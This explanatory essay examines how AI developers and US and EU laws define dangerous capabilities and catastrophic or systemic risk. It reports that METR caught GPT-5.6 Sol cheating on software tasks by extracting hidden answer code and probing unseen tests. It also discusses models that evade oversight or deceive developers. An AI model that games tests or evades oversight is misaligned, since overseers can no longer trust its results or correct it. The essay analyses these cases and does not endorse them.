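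Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) used the phrase in a debate about law. Its 24 authors, who worked for AI companies, universities, think tanks and a law firm, wanted governments to regulate models that might have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The largest developers have since turned the idea into capability thresholds in their safety frameworks.

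Anyone who calls a capability dangerous has to decide what the model can do, who is using it, what those people could have done without it, and what evidence would show the difference. For example, a report that a model can hack hospitals could mean that it found a flaw in a hospital's booking software, or that it broke in and copied the patients' records. Perhaps a novice could use it to do this, or perhaps only a professional hacker could. A free scanning program might have found the same flaw. The model may have succeeded once in a simulation, or repeatedly against real defences. Two people can therefore agree that the model "can hack hospitals" while answering all four questions differently.

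The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to answer most of these questions explicitly. It recommends writing detailed scenarios that specify the attacker, the technique, the stages of the attack and the estimated damage, and identifying where help from AI would make a real difference. Public statements are usually much shorter than these scenarios.

### How three companies word their thresholds

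OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for each kind of capability it tracks, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 defines thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "uplift" levels, where uplift means how much better someone does a harmful task with the model than without it. The table compares the thresholds for biology.

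| Threshold | Able to do what | In whose hands | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | help create known biological or chemical threats | "novices" with a basic relevant technical background | the tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | help develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produce a threat without human help | an expert, or nobody | no alternative named |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | help make or obtain, and use, known types of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | no alternative named |
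| Anthropic, CB-2 | replace the scarce expertise needed to develop new weapons of this kind | a well-resourced team | recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | add expected harm "at severe scale" | people with low to medium resources | having no generative AI |

OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 are similar, since both concern people with some technical training who want to make a weapon that others have made before. Google DeepMind defines its level by the attackers' resources rather than their knowledge, so it could classify a rich amateur or a poor expert differently than the other two companies do. In 2026 Google DeepMind also added a lower "tracked" level, for attacks that would do "significant but not severe harm".

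Whether a model counts as having a dangerous capability can depend on the baseline. Suppose a new model helps novices exactly as much as a rival's model that anyone can already download. It could reach OpenAI's High threshold when measured against 2021, even though it adds nothing to what novices can use today. Companies consider rival models at a later step. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally capable model without comparable safeguards, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change. Google DeepMind considers other public models when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A company can therefore report, without contradicting itself, that a model has a dangerous capability and that releasing it would add little danger.

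The thresholds for cyberattacks differ more. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by carrying out whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. One way to reach Critical, a much higher threshold, is to find and exploit zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the people who could fix them, in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. Google DeepMind's threshold requires only that the model give "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale. Anthropic reported its cyber tests on Mythos 5 separately from the evaluations under its safety framework. It summarised them mainly by comparing Mythos 5 with its own earlier models, which doesn't show whether Mythos 5 is dangerous. Mythos 5 was far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at skills such as exploiting flaws, and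 modestly ahead of Claude Mythos Preview.

These definitions use several words that don't set an exact cut-off. OpenAI's High threshold for biology requires "meaningful" assistance, and CB-1 requires that the model "significantly" help. OpenAI gives figures for the harm it has in mind (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), but not for how much help is meaningful. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, one reader could call the help meaningful because the chance doubled, while another could call it negligible because the chance was still low.

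Google DeepMind's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" can also be read in two ways. It could mean that the added expected harm must itself be severe, or that any added chance of a severe attack counts. Expected harm, like risk as economists calculate it, is probability multiplied by damage. If a model raises the chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 0.1% to 0.2%, it adds 10 expected deaths, which would count only under the second reading.

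Developers have a reasonable excuse for vague wording, because nobody can yet precisely measure a novice's chance of building a weapon. They do set some numbers in advance. OpenAI chooses test scores that indicate a model may have reached a threshold, and Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" for its highest levels. But reaching one of these scores only prompts further assessment. At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders then makes a "holistic judgment" and sends its recommendation to senior management. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the new tracked levels but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement with little external accountability. Because these judgements set the cut-offs in practice, an outsider can't predict from the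 definition alone how a company will classify a borderline model.

### Showing that a capability is present, and being unable to rule it out

A single success shows that a model can do something, at least sometimes. A failure is harder to interpret, because the testers may have given the model poor instructions or too little time, the model may have refused to help, or an attacker may have better tools than the testers did. OpenAI therefore tests versions of its models that rarely refuse, with the best supporting software available, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what people could get a model to do.

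Testers can also miss a capability by chance. A model that succeeds at a task 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 20 times in a row (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). So after 20 straight failures, testers can't exclude a success rate of 14% by the usual statistical standard, and an attacker who could make 100 attempts at that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once. Testers would need about 300 failures in a row to exclude rates above 1%.

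After a round of tests, a developer may have shown that a model has the capability, may have good evidence that it doesn't, or may have neither. "We cannot rule it out" is literally true unless the developer has good evidence of absence, even if the developer has seen the capability in action. But by Grice's maxim of Quantity, a developer that had seen it would be expected to say so, so readers will infer that the developer hasn't shown it. They can't infer how likely the developer thinks it is, because people use the phrase both for possibilities they consider remote and for ones they expect. The phrase also depends on an unstated cut-off for how improbable a capability must be before the developer rules it out.

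In Google DeepMind's framework, a model reaches the tracked level for "stealth and situational awareness" when it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without extra safeguards, the company "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. Whether a model is at this level depends partly on what the company knows, so better evidence could move a model below the level without any change to the model. By contrast, the CBRN and cyber levels describe only what a model enables people to do.

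### OpenAI's statements about hacking, December 2025 to September 2026

In December 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were improving quickly at capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into practice systems to find hidden pieces of text. GPT-5 scored 27% on one in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI was therefore planning "as though each new model could reach" the High level of cybersecurity capability. The headline of Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) presented this planning assumption as a likely outcome and the capability level as a level of risk.

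OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. According to its system card, it was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity at launch, and OpenAI did so as a precaution. The label showed which safeguards applied to the model, not that OpenAI had demonstrated the abilities that High describes. Six months later, OpenAI wrote only that it had "assessed" earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. A reader who saw only the later statement couldn't tell whether any of those models had received the label as a precaution.

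That sentence comes from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), which mainly reported on an unreleased model called Astra, later GPT-6 Astra. The night before publication, after a few days of internal tests and consultation with experts, OpenAI had concluded that it could "not rule out" Critical capability in the model. It described the results as preliminary but strong.

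The choice of words also mattered inside the company. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development of a model that reaches Critical until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI paused only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet new, stricter security controls, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training. These measures went well beyond what it had done for earlier models.

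Journalists turned OpenAI's "cannot rule out" into "may". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) appeared the same day, and Tarre (2026) made a similar change in his headline, *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*, but kept OpenAI's phrase in the article. Both headlines preserve the literal meaning, since "it may rain" means roughly that nothing the speaker knows rules out rain. But saying that a model "may possess" critical hacking capabilities also suggests that someone has found evidence of them, whereas a developer might be unable to rule them out simply because it hasn't looked hard enough.

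In this case there were positive signs, and OpenAI soon adopted similar wording. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that after more tests the company "now" believed Astra met it. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at Critical.

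OpenAI's plain-language explanation of the designation is slightly weaker than the framework's definition. The definition requires a model to work "without human intervention". In September, OpenAI wrote that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws "without a person guiding each step", which would still be true if a person guided some of them. The definition also covers flaws "of all severity levels" in "critical systems", while the explanation covers "many well-protected systems". OpenAI may just have been simplifying, but someone who reads only the explanation will think the cut-off is lower than the one in the framework.

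Three days later, ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, warned its readers about Astra in *Preparing for Impact* (2026). The notice kept the point about human direction "at every stage", but in its title OpenAI "confirms" what Astra can do, whereas OpenAI had written that it believed this. The difference may not matter much to an organisation that has to prepare defences, since waiting for proof could be risky, but it matters a lot to someone judging the evidence.

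All four outside accounts, from Axios to ThaiCERT, described OpenAI's levels as levels of *risk*. OpenAI's thresholds are for capabilities. The risk a capability creates also depends on who can use the model and on its safeguards, so a Critical model on a locked-down computer could pose less risk than a High model that anyone can use without restrictions. But OpenAI makes the two easy to confuse by defining High capabilities as ones that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers much of the same material using the term "systemic risk", which comes from European law, and describes the danger from hacking as one of "significantly lowering the barriers to entry".

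### Significant help below the CB-2 threshold

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 with safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. It gave Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards lifted, to a small number of trusted partners. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In the same paragraph, it judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. These two statements may seem contradictory on a quick reading.

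They are consistent because CB-2 is about replacing experts, not helping them. Imagine two well-funded teams that want to develop a new weapon. The first has a world-leading specialist, and the model cuts its development time from four years to two. The second has no such specialist and fails with or without the model. The model has given the first team very significant uplift, but it hasn't substituted for scarce expertise. The model would cross the CB-2 threshold if it allowed the second team to succeed.

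CB-1 doesn't cover the first team either, because it concerns people with basic training and known kinds of weapons. Anthropic was warning of a danger between its two thresholds, which is that experts become faster and more likely to succeed. Under its definition, "below CB-2" doesn't mean "of little use to sophisticated attackers".

Anthropic called the verdict "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered plant disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, but two of the three teams without such a biologist outscored every team that had one. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

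Anthropic took this as a sign that access to the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But the sample is very small. If all six teams had been equally good, generalists would still have taken the top two places one time in five. All six teams used the model, so the exercise can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. The subject was defence against a crop disease, which may not require the same expertise as making a weapon.

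Anthropic gave two main reasons for keeping Mythos 5 below CB-2. The model mostly recombined published ideas and rarely produced anything the reviewers thought new. It also had poor judgement about strategy, and sometimes carried out a plan after identifying a flaw in it. In a separate exercise, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and scrutiny found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic could not test any of the model's biological designs in a laboratory before release, so it did not know whether they would work.

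These reasons help show where Anthropic set the cut-off for CB-2. A model crosses that threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to make new weapons, but the definition doesn't specify how much of that expertise it must replace. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 might replace world-class experts "in a few areas" but not in most. Someone who thinks a few areas are enough could accept all of Anthropic's evidence and still conclude that the model had crossed the threshold.

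Anthropic also handled doubt differently at the two thresholds. For CB-1, it found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes, so it treated Mythos 5 as having the capability by default, without compelling evidence to the contrary. For CB-2, it weighed the evidence and concluded that the model fell short. If it had required compelling evidence that the model lacked this capability too, it might well have had to treat Mythos 5 as a CB-2 model.

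The verdict made less practical difference than one might expect. Anthropic was worried about the model anyway, so it added new filters to Fable 5 that pass advanced biology questions to an older model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions set them off. When a false alarm occurs, a student or researcher gets a worse answer. This is part of why developers don't treat every model as having every capability they can't rule out.

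### A trial with 153 novices

Most of the evidence about biology comes from written tests and planning exercises. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one that researchers use to deliver genes into cells. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had their safety filters switched off.

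The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about three times in four. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69% against 55%), but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

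So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With the success rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. They therefore designed a further analysis after seeing the results, pooling evidence from all five tasks. It estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all.

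A sceptic can cite the trial as evidence that the danger is exaggerated. The AI group did no better on the outcome the researchers had chosen in advance, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. By the end, people with AI thought it had helped them less than they had believed in the second week. The pooled estimate also makes it unlikely that AI more than roughly tripled the success rate on a typical task.

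A cautious developer can also cite the study. The main comparison was too weak to rule out substantial help from the models, and the pooled estimate suggests they gave some. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A determined attacker would have longer than eight weeks and could practise using the models more than most participants did. The researchers warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

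Part of this disagreement is about what "meaningful" means in OpenAI's threshold. If 10 of every 1,000 novices would succeed at a task without AI, a 1.4-fold effect would raise that to 14, with an interval of about 7 to 26. A sceptic can focus on the hundreds who would still fail, while a developer can focus on the four who wouldn't otherwise have succeeded. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much help to novices counts as meaningful. More data would narrow the interval but wouldn't settle that question.

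The sceptic and the developer also need to check which claim the trial bears on. It compared novices who had AI with novices who had the internet, which fits CB-1 and OpenAI's High quite well. It can't count against Anthropic's statement about well-resourced attackers, because no experts took part. The trial began with models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and added GPT-5 partway through. Developers have since released much more capable models. Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on a test of practical virology questions, while experts averaged 0.22. Hong and colleagues warn that such scores may overestimate how much a model helps novices, who often can't tell a good answer from a bad one. However, the trial can't show how novices would do with Mythos 5.

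### When a model cheats on the test

Testers sometimes can't agree on a number even when they have all the results they need, because they first have to decide what counts as success. METR, the non-profit evaluator, often summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and caught it cheating more often than any other public model tested in the same way. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to find out about tests it wasn't supposed to see.

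METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

The estimates differ so much because they depend heavily on the longest tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day. If the cheating counts as success, Sol still completes more than half of the long tasks, and METR has to guess how much longer a task would have to be before Sol failed half the time. If METR leaves the cheating out, it has no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The top of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

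The right method depends on what someone wants to know. A company that wants Sol to write software should count cheating as failure, because a program that passes a test by stealing the answers is useless. For someone worried about cyberattacks, finding a way around the rules is closer to the capability they want to measure, because an attacker wouldn't care how the model got in. But even they shouldn't rely on the 270-hour figure, because a weakness in a test environment may be much easier to exploit than a bank's defences.

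Transformer reported that, at 11.3 hours, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and less impressive than Claude Mythos. That comparison follows METR's standard rule, but the rule lowers scores more for models that cheat often than for models that rarely do. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, and added that the amount of cheating can depend on how testers word their instructions.

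METR nevertheless concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, which requires the ability to fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI provided. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR understood the review to be a check for confidential information and changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. METR therefore advised readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

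## How laws define catastrophic, critical and systemic risk

Outsiders can dispute Anthropic's judgment that a model falls short of CB-2, but they can't make the company use the term differently. A legislature can decide what a term means for everyone a law applies to, including people who disagree with the definition.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A developer who thinks only a disaster with thousands of deaths is a catastrophe and a state official who thinks ten deaths are enough both have to use that figure under the law, so they don't need to agree on a definition or guess what the other assumes.

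*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, gives a practical reason for such definitions. A company that can't tell whether a rule covers its model may spend money complying with a rule that doesn't apply to it, or be penalized for breaking one that does. Unclear rules also hurt the public, because they provide weaker protection and lead to more lawsuits about what they cover.

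A statutory definition normally governs only the law that contains it, so people can use "catastrophic" differently elsewhere. But SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois also forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer announced that its model "poses no catastrophic risk" when its tests suggested that attackers could use the model to kill 30 people, the announcement would be true under the statutory definition but would mislead a newspaper reader who didn't know that definition. The clause doesn't specify whose understanding counts. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

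### The definitions side by side

California, New York and Illinois use almost the same words in their definitions. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the Californian text. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027.

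The European Union's 2024 AI Act uses different terms. A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply with the Act, which is legally binding.

| | California, New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Main term | "catastrophic risk" | "systemic risk" |
| Harm counted | death, serious injury, and damage to or loss of property | significant effects on the EU market, or harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole |
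| Numbers | more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | none |
| Causal role | the developer's work on the model, or its use or release, "materially" contributes to the harm, and the model does one of three listed things | the risk comes from the model's "high-impact capabilities" and can spread at scale |
| Computing threshold | more than 10²⁶ operations | more than 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption |
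| Reportable event | "critical safety incident" | "serious incident" |
| Time to report | California: 15 days; New York and Illinois: 72 hours | without undue delay; under the code, at most 10 days for a death |

The first of the three listed things is giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of the developer or user. The states exclude risks from information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere and from lawful activity of the federal government. They also exclude harm that a model caused together with other software if the model did not contribute materially.

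A critical safety incident is any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers set during training that determine what it does), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

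The figure of 50 people applies directly only to the second event. One injury is enough for the first and third, and the fourth doesn't require any harm. "Critical" also has a different meaning here than in OpenAI's framework, where it is a level of ability, so a model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold without a critical safety incident.

In the EU, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious harm to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

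Summaries of these definitions can lose important details. The law firm briefing *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) gives California's threshold as "50+ deaths". Under the statute, exactly 50 deaths would not meet the threshold, but 10 deaths and 45 serious injuries would.

### A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Ten thousand chips, each carrying out 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 116 days to complete 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model with half that many, 5 × 10²⁵, and offers it to customers in all three states and the EU.

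All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The model is below that threshold, so it isn't a frontier model in any of them, however well it performs. If the developer has no model above the threshold, it isn't a "frontier developer" either and has no duties under these laws. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the computing and revenue tests in the three laws "materially identical".

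The same model exceeds the threshold in the EU's AI Act by a factor of five, so the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities and puts it in the class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The developer has to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that the model is an exception, but the model stays in the class unless the Commission accepts the argument.

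Most of this difference comes from the size of the number, but the two thresholds also work differently. In the states, the law applies only if a model exceeds the threshold. In the EU, exceeding it creates the presumption, but the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact. It can consider the model's test results, training data size and number of users.

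Further training could change the model's status in the United States, because the states count the operations used for fine-tuning and other additional training towards the total. If the developer used another 6 × 10²⁵ operations to teach the model to write software, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model would become a frontier model. The developer would then have to publish a short transparency report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

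### Sixty deaths and $800 million in damage

Suppose an explosion at a chemical plant kills 60 people and destroys property worth $800 million. An AI model contributed to the explosion, and its developer trained it with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. In one version, a company had asked the model to maintain some software, and the model broke into the plant's control system without anyone telling it to. In the other, the plant's engineers asked the model for a safe pressure setting, and it gave them the wrong number.

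Under the state laws, the analysis for the break-in goes as follows:

1. The model is a frontier model, because 2 × 10²⁶ is more than 10²⁶.
2. The harm is large enough, because 60 is more than 50. The damage falls short of $1 billion, but the law requires only one of the two.
3. The harm came from a single incident.
4. The model did one of the three listed things, since it carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.
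5. The developer's release of the model contributed materially to the deaths, unless the developer can show that something else was to blame, such as a faulty valve.
6. The risk was foreseeable and material.

If all six hold, a catastrophic risk has materialised, and the developer must report it. The same 60 deaths do not count in the engineers' case, which fails at the fourth step because wrong advice about pressure is neither help with a weapon, nor a crime, nor an escape from control.

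The EU has no equivalent of the fourth step. Once a model is in the regulated class, its developer must report an incident that led "directly or indirectly" to a death, whether the model attacked the plant or misinformed its engineers. One death would have been enough to require a report, with or without the $800 million.

| Model and its contribution | Three states | European Union |
|---|---|---|
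| 2 × 10²⁶ operations, broke into the plant | reportable, if steps 5 and 6 hold | reportable |
| 2 × 10²⁶ operations, gave bad advice | not reportable | reportable |
| 5 × 10²⁵ operations, did either | not reportable | reportable |

The last row follows from the first example. The smaller model isn't a frontier model under the states' laws, so its developer wouldn't have to report the explosion even if thousands of people had died.

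New York's answer in the first row would have been different under the version of the RAISE Act enacted in December 2025. That version used the term "critical harm" and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, set the thresholds at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, both of which are higher than the explosion's toll. Within a few months, legislators lowered the death threshold without any new evidence about how many deaths should count as a catastrophe, mainly to bring the law closer to California's.

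A developer could dispute the sixth step. The states define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk", and the second kind of critical safety incident is harm from such a risk. The developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen the break-in, so the explosion didn't result from a catastrophic risk. If a court agreed, the least foreseeable disasters would be the hardest to fit into this category. The developer might still have to report the explosion as a loss of control that caused death, a category that doesn't require the harm to be foreseeable. But the laws don't define "loss of control", and the developer could argue that its customer could have shut the model down at any time.

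The time limits also depend on wording. Suppose the developer finds suspicious records on a Monday but doesn't confirm the break-in until 11 days later. In Illinois, the 72-hour limit starts when the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If the records are enough, it has to report by Thursday. New York's 72 hours run from that moment "or" from the developer's determination, with no rule in the clause for which applies if they differ. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident. If discovery means confirmation, the report is due 26 days after that Monday. All three states require the developer to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if it discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

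### "Systemic risk" in banks and in AI models

"Systemic risk" was a finance term long before European legislators applied it to AI. In finance, it means the risk that trouble in one part of the financial system will spread through the connections between institutions and damage the wider economy. If one bank fails and can't repay the banks that lent to it, they may fail too, leaving businesses that did nothing wrong unable to borrow.

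Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on a model. If thousands of firms build products on one model, a flaw in it can reach all of them. Systemic risk in finance also involves spreading, as when a failed bank's losses reach its lenders.

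The code of practice requires its signatories to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. To an AI regulator, a terrorist using a model to make a chemical weapon would be a clear example of systemic risk. A banking regulator might not call this systemic, because the harm needn't spread from one institution to another.

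A risk can also count as systemic in banking but not under the AI Act. Suppose 40 banks use the same modest trading program, and it triggers sales of the same bonds at all of them on the same morning. A banking regulator would recognise this as systemic risk. The AI Act's definition wouldn't cover it, because the program isn't a general-purpose model and has no high-impact capabilities. An official who moved from a central bank to the EU's AI Office might not notice at first that the term had a different meaning there.

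### Who settles the words that stay open

These definitions use exact numbers, but most of their other terms are imprecise. The state laws don't define how likely a risk must be to count as "material". One reader might count a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack that kills 60 people as material, while another might count a chance that small only if the attack could kill a million. Readers could also disagree about what counts as "expert-level" assistance, "meaningful" oversight or information in a "substantially similar form".

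Developers are the first to interpret these words. A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but it chooses the thresholds itself. It must then follow the framework, and New York's attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. A company's vague wording can therefore become a legal duty. If a framework calls for stronger safeguards when a model gives "meaningful" help, a court may have to decide what the company meant by "meaningful".

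The states' definitions do not use the word "acceptable", which safety engineers rely on, but it is central to the EU's code of practice. Signatories to the code set their own criteria for acceptable systemic risk and then judge whether a model meets them. Companies also set their own limits in their voluntary frameworks, but under the code the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can challenge both the criteria and the result.

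New York and California give their regulators different powers. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules under the RAISE Act, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives and reviews incident reports. Its reporting page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, lists what developers must submit and links to the statute, but doesn't explain when a risk is material or what counts as expert-level assistance.

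From 2028, Illinois will also require each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year to examine whether it has "substantially complied" with its duties on frameworks and transparency. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its payment may not depend on the result. Auditors will have to decide whether the developer followed its framework, but the act doesn't require them to judge whether the framework's thresholds are sensible, so a developer with lenient thresholds could pass.

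Courts have the final say if a case reaches them. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and private citizens can't sue under the act. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The penalties cover failures such as not reporting an incident, misleading the public or ignoring the developer's own framework. Causing a catastrophe isn't in itself a violation, although other laws may make the developer liable for it. New York's act also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm, so the meaning of "materially contribute" is a likely subject for a lawsuit.

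An American dispute over electric motors shows how a court can end up choosing a cut-off. As *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts, a federal energy law covered "small electric motors", and in 2010 the Department of Energy interpreted the term to mean motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor of more than 1 horsepower wasn't small. The court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, which at the time meant that it had to accept that reading.

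The Supreme Court abolished that rule in 2024. A federal court would now choose whichever of the two readings it thought more faithful to the statute, unless Congress had clearly left the definition to the department. The change applies to federal laws, and state courts follow their own states' rules on how much weight to give an agency's view. But "material" is as open to interpretation as "small", so a developer can't be sure whether a judge will put the cut-off where a regulator did.

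Outsiders may learn little about how anyone uses these terms, because incident reports are exempt from the states' public records laws. California must publish a yearly summary from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029, but each will combine and anonymise the incidents. A developer may therefore be unable to find out whether regulators thought a rival's incident was reportable. Developers will also have few published cases to discuss, which makes it harder to learn what others mean by the terms.

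### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

Legislators use computing power to decide which models to regulate, though their concern is what a model might do. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives the main reasons. Models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable. Developers can estimate how much they will use before training begins, so they know early which rules will apply. Outsiders can also check the figure more easily than a claim about capabilities, and companies would find it hard to manipulate.

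California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple it is to determine this, and whether people outside the company can verify the answer. The review doesn't include the definition of "catastrophic risk".

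Critics object that computing power is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, so a legal definition can fail to match the danger if either proxy is poor. Suppose better training methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability every year. A model trained a year from now with the 5 × 10²⁵ operations in the example would be as capable as a 10²⁶ model is today, but the state laws still wouldn't cover it. After about three years and four months, 10²⁵ operations would be enough to match today's 10²⁶ model. A developer could also deliberately stop training just below the threshold.

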